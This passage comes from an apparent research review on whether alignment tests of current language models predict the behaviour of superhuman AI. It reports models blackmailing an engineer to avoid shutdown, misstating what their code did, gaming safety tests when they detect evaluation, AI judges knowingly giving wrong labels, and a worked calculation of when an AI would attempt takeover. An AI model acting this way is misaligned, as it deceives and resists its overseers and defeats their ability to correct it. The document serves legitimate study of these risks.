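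The King Lear problem is that good behaviour under supervision may not last once the supervisor loses power. Lear's two elder daughters flattered him until he gave them his kingdom. Karnofsky compares this with Volkswagen, whose engines turned on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests and emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road. Testers could drive those cars on a road, but nobody can safely give an AI a real opportunity to take control to see what it does.

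The other two problems concern extrapolation. One is that researchers may be studying systems too weak to show the behaviour they worry about, like studying human medicine only in mice. The other is that nobody has any experience of systems far more capable than people. The mouse problem has eased since Karnofsky wrote. For example, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes misstated what its own code did. But this makes the Armstrong problem worse, because a model that can deceive people about its work may also be able to deceive them in a test.

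### How a perfect score can hide a decline

Canale's distinction between observed, audited and true alignment makes the Armstrong problem measurable, at least in principle. Observed alignment is the score on developers' current evaluation, such as the share of detected failures they have fixed. Audited alignment also counts failures an additional audit uncovers. True alignment counts every failure, and nobody can observe it directly because audits miss failures too.

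Canale illustrates the gap with a toy model of an AI that has four types of failure. The evaluation never detects one of them, deception. As the AI grows to n times its original size, the rates change relative to sycophancy: deception increases by a factor of n^0.3 and reward hacking by n^0.15, while jailbreaks decrease by a factor of n^0.4. The table gives each type's share of new failures.

| Type of failure | Detected? | Share at the original size | Share at 2,600 times the size |
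|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Yes | 40% | 1% |
| Sycophancy | Yes | 30% | 15% |
| Reward hacking | Yes | 20% | 32% |
| Deception | No | 10% | 52% |

The developers fix every failure they detect, so observed alignment is 100% at both sizes. True alignment is the share of all failures that they fix, and it falls from 90% to 48%.

An audit gives a better estimate only if it keeps working. If C is the number of corrected failures, U the number of undetected ones and p the share of those that the audit finds, then

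audited alignment = C / (C + pU).

With p at 80%, audited alignment falls from 92% to 53%, which is close to the truth. But if larger models hide their deception better and p drops to 8%, audited alignment stays at 92% while true alignment falls by almost half.

Canale chose these growth rates for illustration, and the decline depends on them. If deception grew more slowly than reward hacking, true alignment would eventually approach 100%. Auditors who know p can correct for it by dividing the number of failures they find by p. They can estimate p by planting known failures and measuring the fraction the audit finds, but planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones.

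A weakening judge also distorts exponents. If the number of failures grows as N^1.1 but the share that a judge detects shrinks as N^−0.3, the detected failures grow only as N^0.8. Researchers could conclude that the alignment burden grows more slowly than a budget proportional to N when it grows faster. Canale suggests making each measurement twice, once with a fixed judge and once with a judge that grows with the model. A difference between the two exponents would show how much of the trend comes from the judge.

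### Finding contradictions without knowing the answer

People can sometimes detect a mistake without knowing the right answer. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, whatever happens in the tournament. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) generalises this test to other sets of questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, and searches for cases where the model's answers violate that relation.

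"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" first tests Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program that rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling rights doesn't change who should win, so the ratings should match. In 200,000 such positions, the ratings differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Ratings should also hardly change after the program plays its own recommended move. In one position from a master game, Leela's estimate of Black's chance of winning dropped from 68% to 0% after the recommended move, because the move allowed White to checkmate.

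When Leela examined eight times as many positions before giving a rating, the number of contradictions fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. The decline was almost a straight line on a log-log plot, and these factors correspond to exponents between about −0.5 and −0.9. Researchers therefore measured a regularity in a superhuman system's errors without knowing the correct ratings. But the count depends on how they search. An algorithm that deliberately looked for contradictions found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did.

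Fluri and colleagues also asked two of OpenAI's models for forecasts. The table gives the share of strong contradictions on each check.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite should add up to 100% | 53% | 11% |
| Rewording a question should not change the answer | 31% | 13% |
| Quantities such as sports records should move in only one direction over time | 42% | 16% |
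| Linked probabilities should obey Bayes' rule | 69% | 59% |

The stronger model did much better on the simple checks but only slightly better on Bayes' rule, so a trend based on the simple checks would overestimate improvement on the complex one. Telling GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite reduced contradictions on the first check to 3%, but did not improve its results on rewording or Bayes' rule.

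Passing these checks does not show that the answers are right. A forecaster that gave every event a 50% chance would pass the checks on opposites, rewording and Bayes' rule without knowing anything about the events. Fluri and colleagues suggest that the method might expose lies, assuming that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. That assumption becomes less reliable as models get better at lying consistently.

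### Learning from a weaker supervisor

If people can't judge a superhuman model's work reliably, training it on their judgements might teach it their mistakes. It might also draw out what the model already knows. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by using a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the strong model on correct answers to see how well it could do.

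They report the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers, a measure that later work such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also uses:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the strong model trained on correct answers 90%, PGR is 0.5. A student that only copied its supervisor would score 0.

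On 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also rewarded confidence in its own predictions, which let it depart from the supervisor's mistakes. Results were poor for reward modelling, the task closest to how developers train assistants, and no method worked well in every setting.

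These figures depend on knowing the correct answers. Without those answers, nobody can train the copy that sets the ceiling, so researchers can't calculate PGR for questions that people can't answer. Burns and colleagues held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until the end, but they also compared results with the correct answers many times while improving their methods, which developers of superhuman models could not do.

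Burns and colleagues name two further differences that make their experiment easier than the real problem. A strong model has probably learned little about imitating a small model's errors. A superhuman model will have learned a great deal about how people think, so it may copy their errors more readily. The strong models' training data also included human text with human-level answers, but no text contains superhuman knowledge, which may make that knowledge harder to draw out.

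Later research has partly explained when the method works. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) models it as drawing out knowledge that the strong model gained in pretraining. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error that depend mainly on the supervisor's quality and the training objective. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports from large experiments that adding labels can eventually eliminate the student's advantage, even when the student is far more capable than its supervisor.

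A larger gap between supervisor and student also seems to make supervision less effective. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters improved more under a supervisor of the same size than under one with 1.5 billion. But stronger students made better use of weak supervision, so the gap is not the only influence, and these combinations of sizes are too few to establish a formula.

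Weak supervision can sometimes recover abilities that a model hides. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* describes a 2026 experiment that combined training on weak demonstrations with reinforcement learning from weak rewards. This recovered between 86% and 99% of the hidden ability, except when the model knew it was being trained.

### Debate and the capability gap

In a debate, two AI systems defend opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them. The hope is that an honest debater can point out a flaw the judge would have missed. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the theory, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can only make quick checks can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.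 In experiments with real models, weak judges could be useful but failed when the gap in capability became too large.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight depends on this gap. They had language models play four games between a "Guard", which tries to keep control, and a "Houdini", which tries to defeat it. They gave each model an Elo rating for each role and compared both with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. Their formula assumes that a model's skill in a game stays flat until it is competent enough to play, then rises in a straight line with general ability, then levels off.

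| Game | The Guard's task | What decided the outcome | Guard's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the debater with the right answer | Known answers | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Vote out a player with a hidden role | Rules of the game | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Automated tests and the Guard's verdict | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | Another AI model | 9.4% |

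Debate's success rate at this gap is close to the 50% that a judge would score by tossing a coin. The percentages are calculated from the fitted lines rather than measured directly, and they assume the best possible number of oversight stages. For even stronger Houdinis, success falls further in the other games and stays close to 50% in debate.

In debate, stronger judges chose correctly more often, but stronger debaters did not win more often against the judge. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attacker more than the monitor. Stronger attackers wrote more backdoors that worked, but those backdoors were no harder to detect. The attackers' improvement with general ability therefore partly reflected programming skill, and a forecaster who took it as a trend in deception would be misled.

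Engels and colleagues also calculated what happens if a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Suppose skill in both roles rises by one point for each point of general ability, and that between equally able models the Guard has a 400-point advantage. A Guard that directly oversees a model 800 points stronger has only a 9% chance of success. With four stages of 200 points each, the Guard has a 200-point advantage at each stage and succeeds 76% of the time. All four stages must succeed, so the overall chance is

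0.76 × 0.76 × 0.76 × 0.76 ≈ 33%.

Eight stages would reduce it to 27%, because each added stage is another chance to fail. The calculation assumes that any model that passes becomes a trustworthy Guard and that failures at different stages are independent. If a flaw in one Guard made the next more likely to miss the same problem, the estimate would be wrong.

In all these experiments, researchers used a known answer, a test program, the rules of a game or another model as a proxy for the truth. They also told the Houdinis to deceive, so the results don't show what a model would do without that instruction. Researchers can't assume that an AI judge is neutral either. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of July 2026* (2026) reports that judges based on Claude knowingly gave wrong labels up to 86% of the time when the correct label would have trained away behaviour they endorsed.

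### A disputed law of evaluation awareness

Even a perfect judge of what happened in a test could be wrong about ordinary use if the model behaves differently when it recognises the test. A law for how this evaluation awareness grows with model size would help researchers forecast when their tests will become unreliable. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported such a law, based on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters.

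The researchers examined the models' internal activity instead of questioning the models. For each layer, they recorded this activity on 203 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair associated with testing and the other with ordinary use. The difference between the average activity for the two kinds of prompt gives a direction, known as a probe. They then checked how well the probe distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones in a separate set of 400. They used the best layer in each model and measured how far its AUROC was from 0.5, the score for guessing. This distance grew with model size, and the researchers describe the growth as a power law.

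In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) used the same 400 prompts and nearly the same method but compared more model sizes within a family. Manek also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test.

| Model family | Parameters | AUROC of the best probe | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.71 | 56% |
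| | 1.5 billion | 0.79 | 49% |
| | 3 billion | 0.79 | 48% |
| | 7 billion | 0.69 | 59% |
| | 14 billion | 0.75 | 62% |
| | 32 billion | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.76 | 77% |
| | 9 billion | 0.66 | 61% |
| | 27 billion | 0.59 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.87 | 51% |
| | 3 billion | 0.69 | 52% |

With 400 prompts, each AUROC has a standard error of nearly 0.03. The differences among the largest Qwen models could therefore be noise, but the fall in Gemma 2 is too large to be noise. The Llama result comes from only two model sizes, and the smaller model gave a usable answer to just 60% of the direct questions.

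The two studies disagree partly because of their choice of models. The 2025 study left Qwen out of its main analysis because of unusual results and concerns that the models had seen test data. Its appendix reports that awareness did not rise with size in that family. Manek's two checks found no sign that Qwen had memorised test questions, but they could not rule out more general familiarity with AI testing. Of the families in the 2025 analysis, only Gemma 3 had more than two listed sizes, so the overall trend relied heavily on comparisons between families. The largest Gemma model in that analysis was also an outlier. The two studies used different generations of Gemma and Llama, and both results could be correct for the models they tested.

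The studies may also have scored their probes differently. The 2025 study measured how far AUROC was from 0.5 in either direction, so it would detect a probe that separates test prompts from others by reliably scoring them lower. Manek reports the highest AUROC, which could miss a strong probe of this kind. Reanalysing both sets of models with one score would show how much this matters.

Internal signals also don't establish what a model will do. The Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters had the strongest signals in their family but did no better than chance when asked, so a law describing how the signal grows would not also describe behaviour. The proposed power law also could not continue indefinitely, because an AUROC's distance from 0.5 cannot exceed 0.5. Manek's results count against a universal law for open models of this size, but they do not show how awareness changes in much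 larger ones.

Evidence from successive releases points more consistently to an increase in evaluation awareness. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found it in models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models rose from almost no awareness to near the level of American ones within a few months. In November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor reported in METR's *Notes*, based on 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. New releases differ in training as well as size, so none of this confirms a law relating evaluation awareness to model size.

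*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's investigators found signs that a model's awareness of being evaluated had shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

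*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that all six models studied behaved safely less often in tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. A safety test can therefore make a model look less safe than it is if the model misunderstands the test's purpose.

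peralice found the more worrying effect, in very tentative experiments on tasks that tempt a model to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned a test of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The added sentence said what the test measured, which may be why it had an effect when Hsu and Arnesen's plain announcement did not. It also changes the apparent progress between the two versions. Without the sentence, cheating fell by 40% from Fable 5.1 to 5.2, and with it, by 87%.

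## Whether findings on today's models carry over to superhuman ones

Better tests would help researchers describe current models more accurately, but people who accept the same measurements still disagree about whether those descriptions would apply to a superhuman model. Optimists point out that findings about AI have often still held after large changes in the technology. Pessimists reply that the first system able to overpower its makers will differ in the most important respect from every system anyone has tested.

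### Findings that outlived earlier changes

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt made the optimists' case in 2022. He had previously argued that current trends are a poor guide to future AI because abilities can emerge abruptly. He saw no contradiction, since a finding about how neural networks behave can remain true after a trend in their scores has broken. His argument runs roughly as follows:

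1. Several findings about neural networks survived qualitative changes, such as the arrival of pretraining and of few-shot learning (picking up a task from a few examples).
2. They survived because some mechanism kept them true, even if researchers recognised it only afterwards.
3. Similar mechanisms will probably operate in future networks.
4. So carefully chosen findings will probably survive further changes, provided that researchers ask what might stop each one.

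Steinhardt's best example is the adversarial example, an input altered slightly to make a network get it wrong. Researchers discovered these in image classifiers in 2013. He wrote that every neural network he knew of had this weakness, and that adversarial training was the main partial remedy for all of them.

That finding has held up well. Superhuman Go programs have exploitable blind spots, whichever type of network they use, and jailbreaks exploit a similar weakness in language models. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) still treat resistance to jailbreaks as something safety training has yet to secure.

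Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a mechanism in 2014. Much of a network's work consists of weighted sums of its inputs. If an attacker shifts each of n inputs by a small amount ε, always in the direction that raises the sum, the sum grows by

ε · n · m,

where m is the average size of the weights. With 150,000 inputs, about as many as in a small colour image, and with ε and m both at 0.01, the sum rises by 15, although no single input contributes more than a tiny amount. Nothing in this depends on how capable the network is. The explanation is incomplete, however, and it does not account for KataGo's trouble with rings of stones. The finding also supports only a general forecast, as it did in Go.

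Steinhardt's claim that pretrained networks need fewer examples to learn something new has also held up. He expected the number needed to keep falling until a handful was enough. In Canale's experiments, a few hundred examples corrected sycophancy even in a model with 72 billion parameters. But small datasets can also teach harmful behaviour, as when about 6,000 examples of insecure code caused emergent misalignment in GPT-4o.

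Steinhardt's third claim was more of a prediction. On a scale from 0, where a network's behaviour in unfamiliar situations is random, to 10, where it is exactly what the developers intended, he placed networks at about 8. The estimate assumed diverse training data and high accuracy on familiar cases, around 97% for a yes-or-no task. An image model trained only on American photographs may misread a French street sign, probably by ignoring the text or mistaking the sign for a similar American one. If a network has only a few natural ways to extend what it has learned, a weak signal should be enough to select the right one. Steinhardt thought "do what people want" and "fool people" would both be among the natural options.

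Emergent misalignment fits half of this. Models trained on a narrow flaw extended it in a recognisable direction, towards a generally bad character, but their developers would have rated the result far below 8. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models given identical fine-tuning can end up with different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they had trained on beforehand. The fine-tuning examples alone therefore did not determine which natural extension a model adopted. Steinhardt accepted that supervising a model's outputs could not separate honesty from skilful deception, and hoped that tools for reading its internal activity would make this possible.

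He also accepted that measurements would be unreliable for a deceptive AI much more intelligent than people. He thinks the task is to steer training so that nobody builds one. His argument is therefore about earlier models, and it does not explain how developers would know they had avoided building such a system.

### The argument from the first decisive case

Yudkowsky and Soares set out the opposing argument in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, another page on the website of their book. Its premises are:

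1. Researchers can safely test an alignment method only on systems too weak to overpower people.
2. The method then has to work on a system, or a group of systems, that could overpower people.
3. The stronger system has a real opportunity to take control and can recognise it, which changes the conditions under which it acts.
4. Any inference from the weaker system to the stronger one relies on a theory of how an AI's thinking changes in between, and nobody can test that theory beforehand.
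5. If the method fails, nobody gets to try again.

The method must therefore work the first time, in conditions where nobody has tried it. They compare this with making a co-worker, Bob, the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he could be trusted to rule a country. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up, so his restraint is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Researchers could try to convince a weak AI that it has a real chance to seize power, but this test would work only on AIs that are easy enough to fool, which excludes the superhuman ones.

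Their example from physics shows how much evidence a theory can accumulate before it fails. Newton defined momentum as mass times velocity. At the Earth's orbital speed, the true value is about five parts in a billion greater. At half the speed of light it is 15% greater, and at 99% it is seven times as great. Measurements at familiar speeds therefore fitted Newton's formula almost perfectly, as measurements taken before a sharp bend in a scaling law fit the earlier trend. One of the few early warnings was that Mercury's orbit drifted by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicted. A regulator who refused to approve an interstellar mission because of so small a discrepancy would have seemed absurd.

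Yudkowsky adds engineering cases in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). NASA built its Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio. In 1982 an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further corrections. The Mars Observer probe was lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators thought that fuel and oxidiser had most likely leaked past a valve during eleven months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth had reproduced those eleven months. NASA knew all the relevant physics, whereas researchers understand far less about what goes on inside an AI.

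These cases show that good engineers can fail in this way, but not how often. *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* objects that the book describes reactor and spacecraft accidents without counting the reactors and missions that succeeded. It also argues that experience with AI so far does not suggest a single threshold beyond which everything is lost. An essay in Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven, partly because it depends on what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

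Premise 3 needs the most support. A real opportunity to take control changes an AI's behaviour only if the AI had been holding back for lack of one. An AI that is holding back and an AI with no wish to take control would pass the same tests, which is the King Lear problem again.

### How much of the problem preparation can remove

Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from weaker AI but thinks they will not learn enough. Much of the discussion of his essay is about whether he denies the first point. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, accepts in that discussion that there will be critical attempts. He thinks that each level of capability brings some probability of irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work on weaker systems can lower that probability substantially. How much it does so depends on the time available, the quality of the work and how closely the weaker systems resemble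 the stronger ones.

Some invented numbers make the disagreement clearer. If AI passes through five levels and each carries a 10% risk, the chance of getting through all five is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 59%.

If lessons from each level halve the risk at the next, the chance rises to about 82%. If the risk is instead close to zero at the first four levels, because the systems are too weak to do lasting harm, and 80% at the fifth, then four successes provide almost no evidence about the fifth. The outcome then depends on whether the lessons from harmless failures apply there. Marks and Yudkowsky disagree about how much such lessons would reduce the risk, and neither the essay nor the replies contain a measurement of it.

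evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, illustrates how someone can draw a pessimistic conclusion from encouraging data. Writing as an Anthropic researcher, he judges most current language models to be pretty well aligned, yet remains very worried about future ones. *Returning to ARC* gives one reason for such worry. Methods that monitor and control an AI should stop working once people cannot recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out to them. Nobody knows when that will happen. Because the methods share this weakness, they could all fail at about the same time, plausibly before AI is broadly superhuman.

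### What gradual progress would provide

Google DeepMind's strategy explicitly relies on what Shah and colleagues call approximate continuity, the assumption that general capabilities will not jump when inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. If this holds, developers can test their methods on each generation of models and discover mistaken assumptions as they appear, and they need to plan only for the next several steps in scale. The strategy covers AI that matches or exceeds the best 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the novel risks of superintelligence to later work.

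The assumption doesn't limit progress per year. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that AI will automate AI research, so the inputs could grow very quickly. Even if progress were gradual per unit of input, developers could still go through several generations of models in a few months.

A new training method that produced a large gain from a small increase in inputs would violate the assumption directly. But capability can also rise smoothly while behaviour changes suddenly, as it did when Pan's larger traffic agents started parking on the slip road. Suppose an AI would gain G by taking control and lose L if it tried and failed, and that it succeeds with probability p. If it simply maximises expected value, it tries when

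p · G > (1 − p) · L, or p > L / (G + L).

If G is four times L, the threshold is 20%. Generations with a 1%, 5% and 19% chance of success would all behave well, but one with a 21% chance would not. A trend line through the first three would wrongly predict good behaviour from the fourth.

Real systems may estimate their chances of success less exactly, which could give developers some warning. If an AI's estimate varies between runs with a standard deviation of five percentage points, a model whose true chance is 10% would overestimate it enough to try in about 2% of runs. Developers running many copies would then see failed attempts before a dangerous model existed. The inconsistency that Hägele's team measured could provide such warning, but a highly consistent agent would give much less.

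Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* also predicts a warning period, in which severe misalignment, where an AI strategically deceives its developers, becomes at least 5% likely well before the overall risk is comparably high, because AIs still lack the abilities and permissions to do the worst damage. Its rough guess is that, without specific countermeasures, AIs that triple the speed of AI research would pose a risk as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover, rising to 5% for a tenfold speed-up and 25% for AIs only just able to fully automate the research. Such a warning period is less likely if models keep reasoning in readable text. Overall risk would then be lower, but severe misalignment might become plausible only when capabilities were already very high, leaving less of it to study beforehand.

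Warning signs also help only if researchers can see them. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, each generation may provide less information about the next even though capability rises gradually.

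Gradual progress therefore shortens the final step into untested conditions but does not eliminate it. Yudkowsky's essay compares this to the German invasion of France in 1940. The battalions crossed the border one after another, but the French could not rebuild their defences between one and the next.

### Why a model ship can predict a real one

Engineers sometimes extrapolate confidently to something nobody has built. Naval architects tow a small model of a planned ship through a long tank and calculate how much power the ship will need. The method dates from the 1870s, when the English engineer William Froude worked out which measurements carry over to the full-size ship.

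A moving ship has to overcome the resistance of the waves it makes and the friction of water along its hull. The wave pattern depends on how the ship's speed v compares with the speed of waves about as long as the ship. The Froude number expresses this ratio:

Fr = v / √(g · L),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the length of the ship. If the model has the same shape as the ship and the same Froude number, the equations for the waves are the same for both, apart from the units. A ship 200 metres long at 10 metres per second has a Froude number of 0.23. A model at 1/25 of the size is 8 metres long and has the same Froude number at 2 metres per second. The ship's wave resistance is then 25³, or about 15,600, times the model's, ignoring the small difference in density between fresh water and seawater.

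Friction doesn't scale this way. It depends on the Reynolds number, v · L / ν, where ν is the viscosity of the water. To match the ship's Reynolds number as well, the engineers would have to tow the model at 250 metres per second. Instead they calculate the model's friction from a separate formula, subtract it from the total resistance, scale up the remainder and add the calculated friction of the full-size ship. Multiplying the model's total resistance by 15,600 would overestimate the friction by a factor of about two.

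Towing-tank tests are reliable because theory identifies what has to be the same for the scale model and the ship, and which part of the measurement does not carry over. Without that theory, more towing runs could not make the tests reliable.

Biologists have extrapolated successfully with less theory. Steinhardt cites the phage group, who studied viruses that infect bacteria and made discoveries that apply to all life. That worked because living things share an ancestry and much of their molecular machinery. A commenter objected that those biologists already knew a lot about people and could look for mechanisms that people share. AI researchers are more like aliens who have to predict what humans are like after seeing only *E. coli*, and who might conclude that humans reproduce by splitting in two.

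### Looking for a Froude number in AI

Andy Jones's results on the board game Hex come close to a Froude number. If C\* is the computing power needed to reach perfect play on a given board, the formula for a program's rating becomes

Elo = 510 · log₁₀(C / C\*).

In Jones's experiments with the board game Hex, a program trained with a tenth of the compute needed for perfect play (C\*) falls 510 Elo points short of perfect play, on both small and large boards. Matching the ratio of training compute to C\* therefore lets a small board stand in for a larger one, much as matching the Froude number lets a model ship stand in for a full-sized one. But Jones found this relationship by fitting curves, and no theory implies that it must hold beyond the boards he tested.

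For human oversight, the obvious candidate is the gap in ability between the overseer and the system. If only the gap mattered, a small model overseeing a slightly larger one could represent people overseeing a slightly superhuman AI. Suppose the overseer has general ability H and the system H + d, and that their skill at the oversight game rises by a and b points for each point of general ability. Leaving out a constant, the overseer's advantage is

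a · H − b · (H + d) = (a − b) · H − b · d.

The term in H disappears only if a equals b. In Backdoor Code, one of the games that Engels and colleagues tested, b was greater than a. If the difference were 0.5, the overseer would lose 50 points relative to its opponent for every 100 points of general ability that both sides gained, even though the gap in general ability between them stayed the same. Experiments on small models would then overestimate how well oversight works with larger ones.

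If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a test on a weak model must match a superhuman AI's own estimate of what it could gain by seizing control and how likely it is to succeed. Researchers can try to do this by staging a convincing opportunity for the weak model to seize control. Unlike towing a scale model of a ship through a tank, this test depends on deceiving its subject.

Researchers also have no way to calculate the effect of a model's incompetence separately, as physicists can for friction. When a small model misbehaves, part of the cause may be incompetence, which should shrink with scale, and part may be a tendency that persists or grows. Splitting error into bias and variance is a step towards separating them, but a useful theory would have to predict how each part changes in models that nobody has trained.

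### Whether alignment training reaches unfamiliar situations

Without such a theory, researchers can at least test whether good behaviour carries over to situations unlike those in training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines a failure in which Claude 4 models, in fictional scenarios, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Almost all of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, without tools such as email. The paper concludes that this training was adequate for chat, but that when the models acted as agents in situations it didn't cover, they fell back on patterns from pretraining, including stories about badly behaved AIs.

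One study compared remedies on Claude Sonnet 4 using three honeypots, or staged opportunities to misbehave: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training material | Amount (tokens) | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, where the AI declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, where the AI also explains its values | about 30 million | 3% |
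| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice came from ordinary chats in which the user, not the AI, had to make the decision. Training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much material that closely resembled the test. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit, where the models trained on honeypots improved little. A developer who looked only at the honeypot scores would have thought both methods had solved the problem.

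The advice's effect depended mostly on a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave). Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%, almost as high as with no added training, even though the advice was just as unlike the test. The researchers also compared many datasets on these same honeypots, so the best scores probably somewhat overstate how well the method works. The audit is better evidence because the training material did not imitate it.

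In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour and so pushed in the same direction. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking in an environment that encourages it. This limitation could be important. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首席科学家：我们已造出异星心智 全人类都要刹车了* (2026), a Chinese summary of *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki describes two ways of teaching values, one of which breaks down in new situations and the other under intensive training.

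Lindsey's assessment in December was less encouraging than the May results. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov's team had to search for methods that carried over and found that the most direct one did not. Pachocki describes a similarly mixed result in a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, where some trained principles held in new circumstances and others failed.

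None of this shows what happens as models become more capable. Anthropic has used the methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and reports improvements, but Kutasov's team has no systematic evidence on how they scale. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested the effect of size directly in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. AI agents developed remedies for ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks, and the best remedies still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had trained. That is useful for the next model in a series, but a model 4.7 times larger than one with 32 billion parameters has only about 150 billion, which is below the sizes at which Schreiber and Goldstein found that insecure code made open models broadly misaligned.

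## Whether the findings can arrive in time

A finding that holds for much larger models is useful only if developers have it before they build a system whose safety depends on it. Slow research or rapid improvement in models shortens the time between establishing a regularity and needing it.

### From a pattern to a safeguard

To establish a regularity, researchers notice a pattern, other teams replicate it, and somebody tests it on a new generation of models that weren't used to find it. Developers then need enough time to turn the regularity into a safeguard, such as a training method or a rule about when to release a model, before safety depends on it.

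The scaling law for loss is one example of how long this can take. Kaplan's team at OpenAI published the first version in 2020, Hoffmann's team corrected its advice in 2022, and outsiders found errors in Hoffmann's constants in 2024. Loss is also far easier to measure than honesty. A remedy can come sooner when a failure is easy to reproduce. Anthropic reported the blackmail by Claude 4 models in May 2025 and was using new training methods against it by the release of Claude Opus 4.5 that November. More researchers can speed up replication, but nobody can test a pattern on the next generation of models until those models exist.

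Suppose the system that depends on a regularity is D months away at the old pace of progress, progress speeds up by a factor v, and researchers need E months to establish the regularity. Then

lead time = D / v − E.

If the system is due in 36 months at the old pace (D) and the regularity takes 14 months to establish (E), the lead time is 22 months. Doubling the pace cuts the lead time to 4 months, which is too short if the safeguard takes 6 months to build. If the pace triples, the system arrives two months before anyone has established the regularity.

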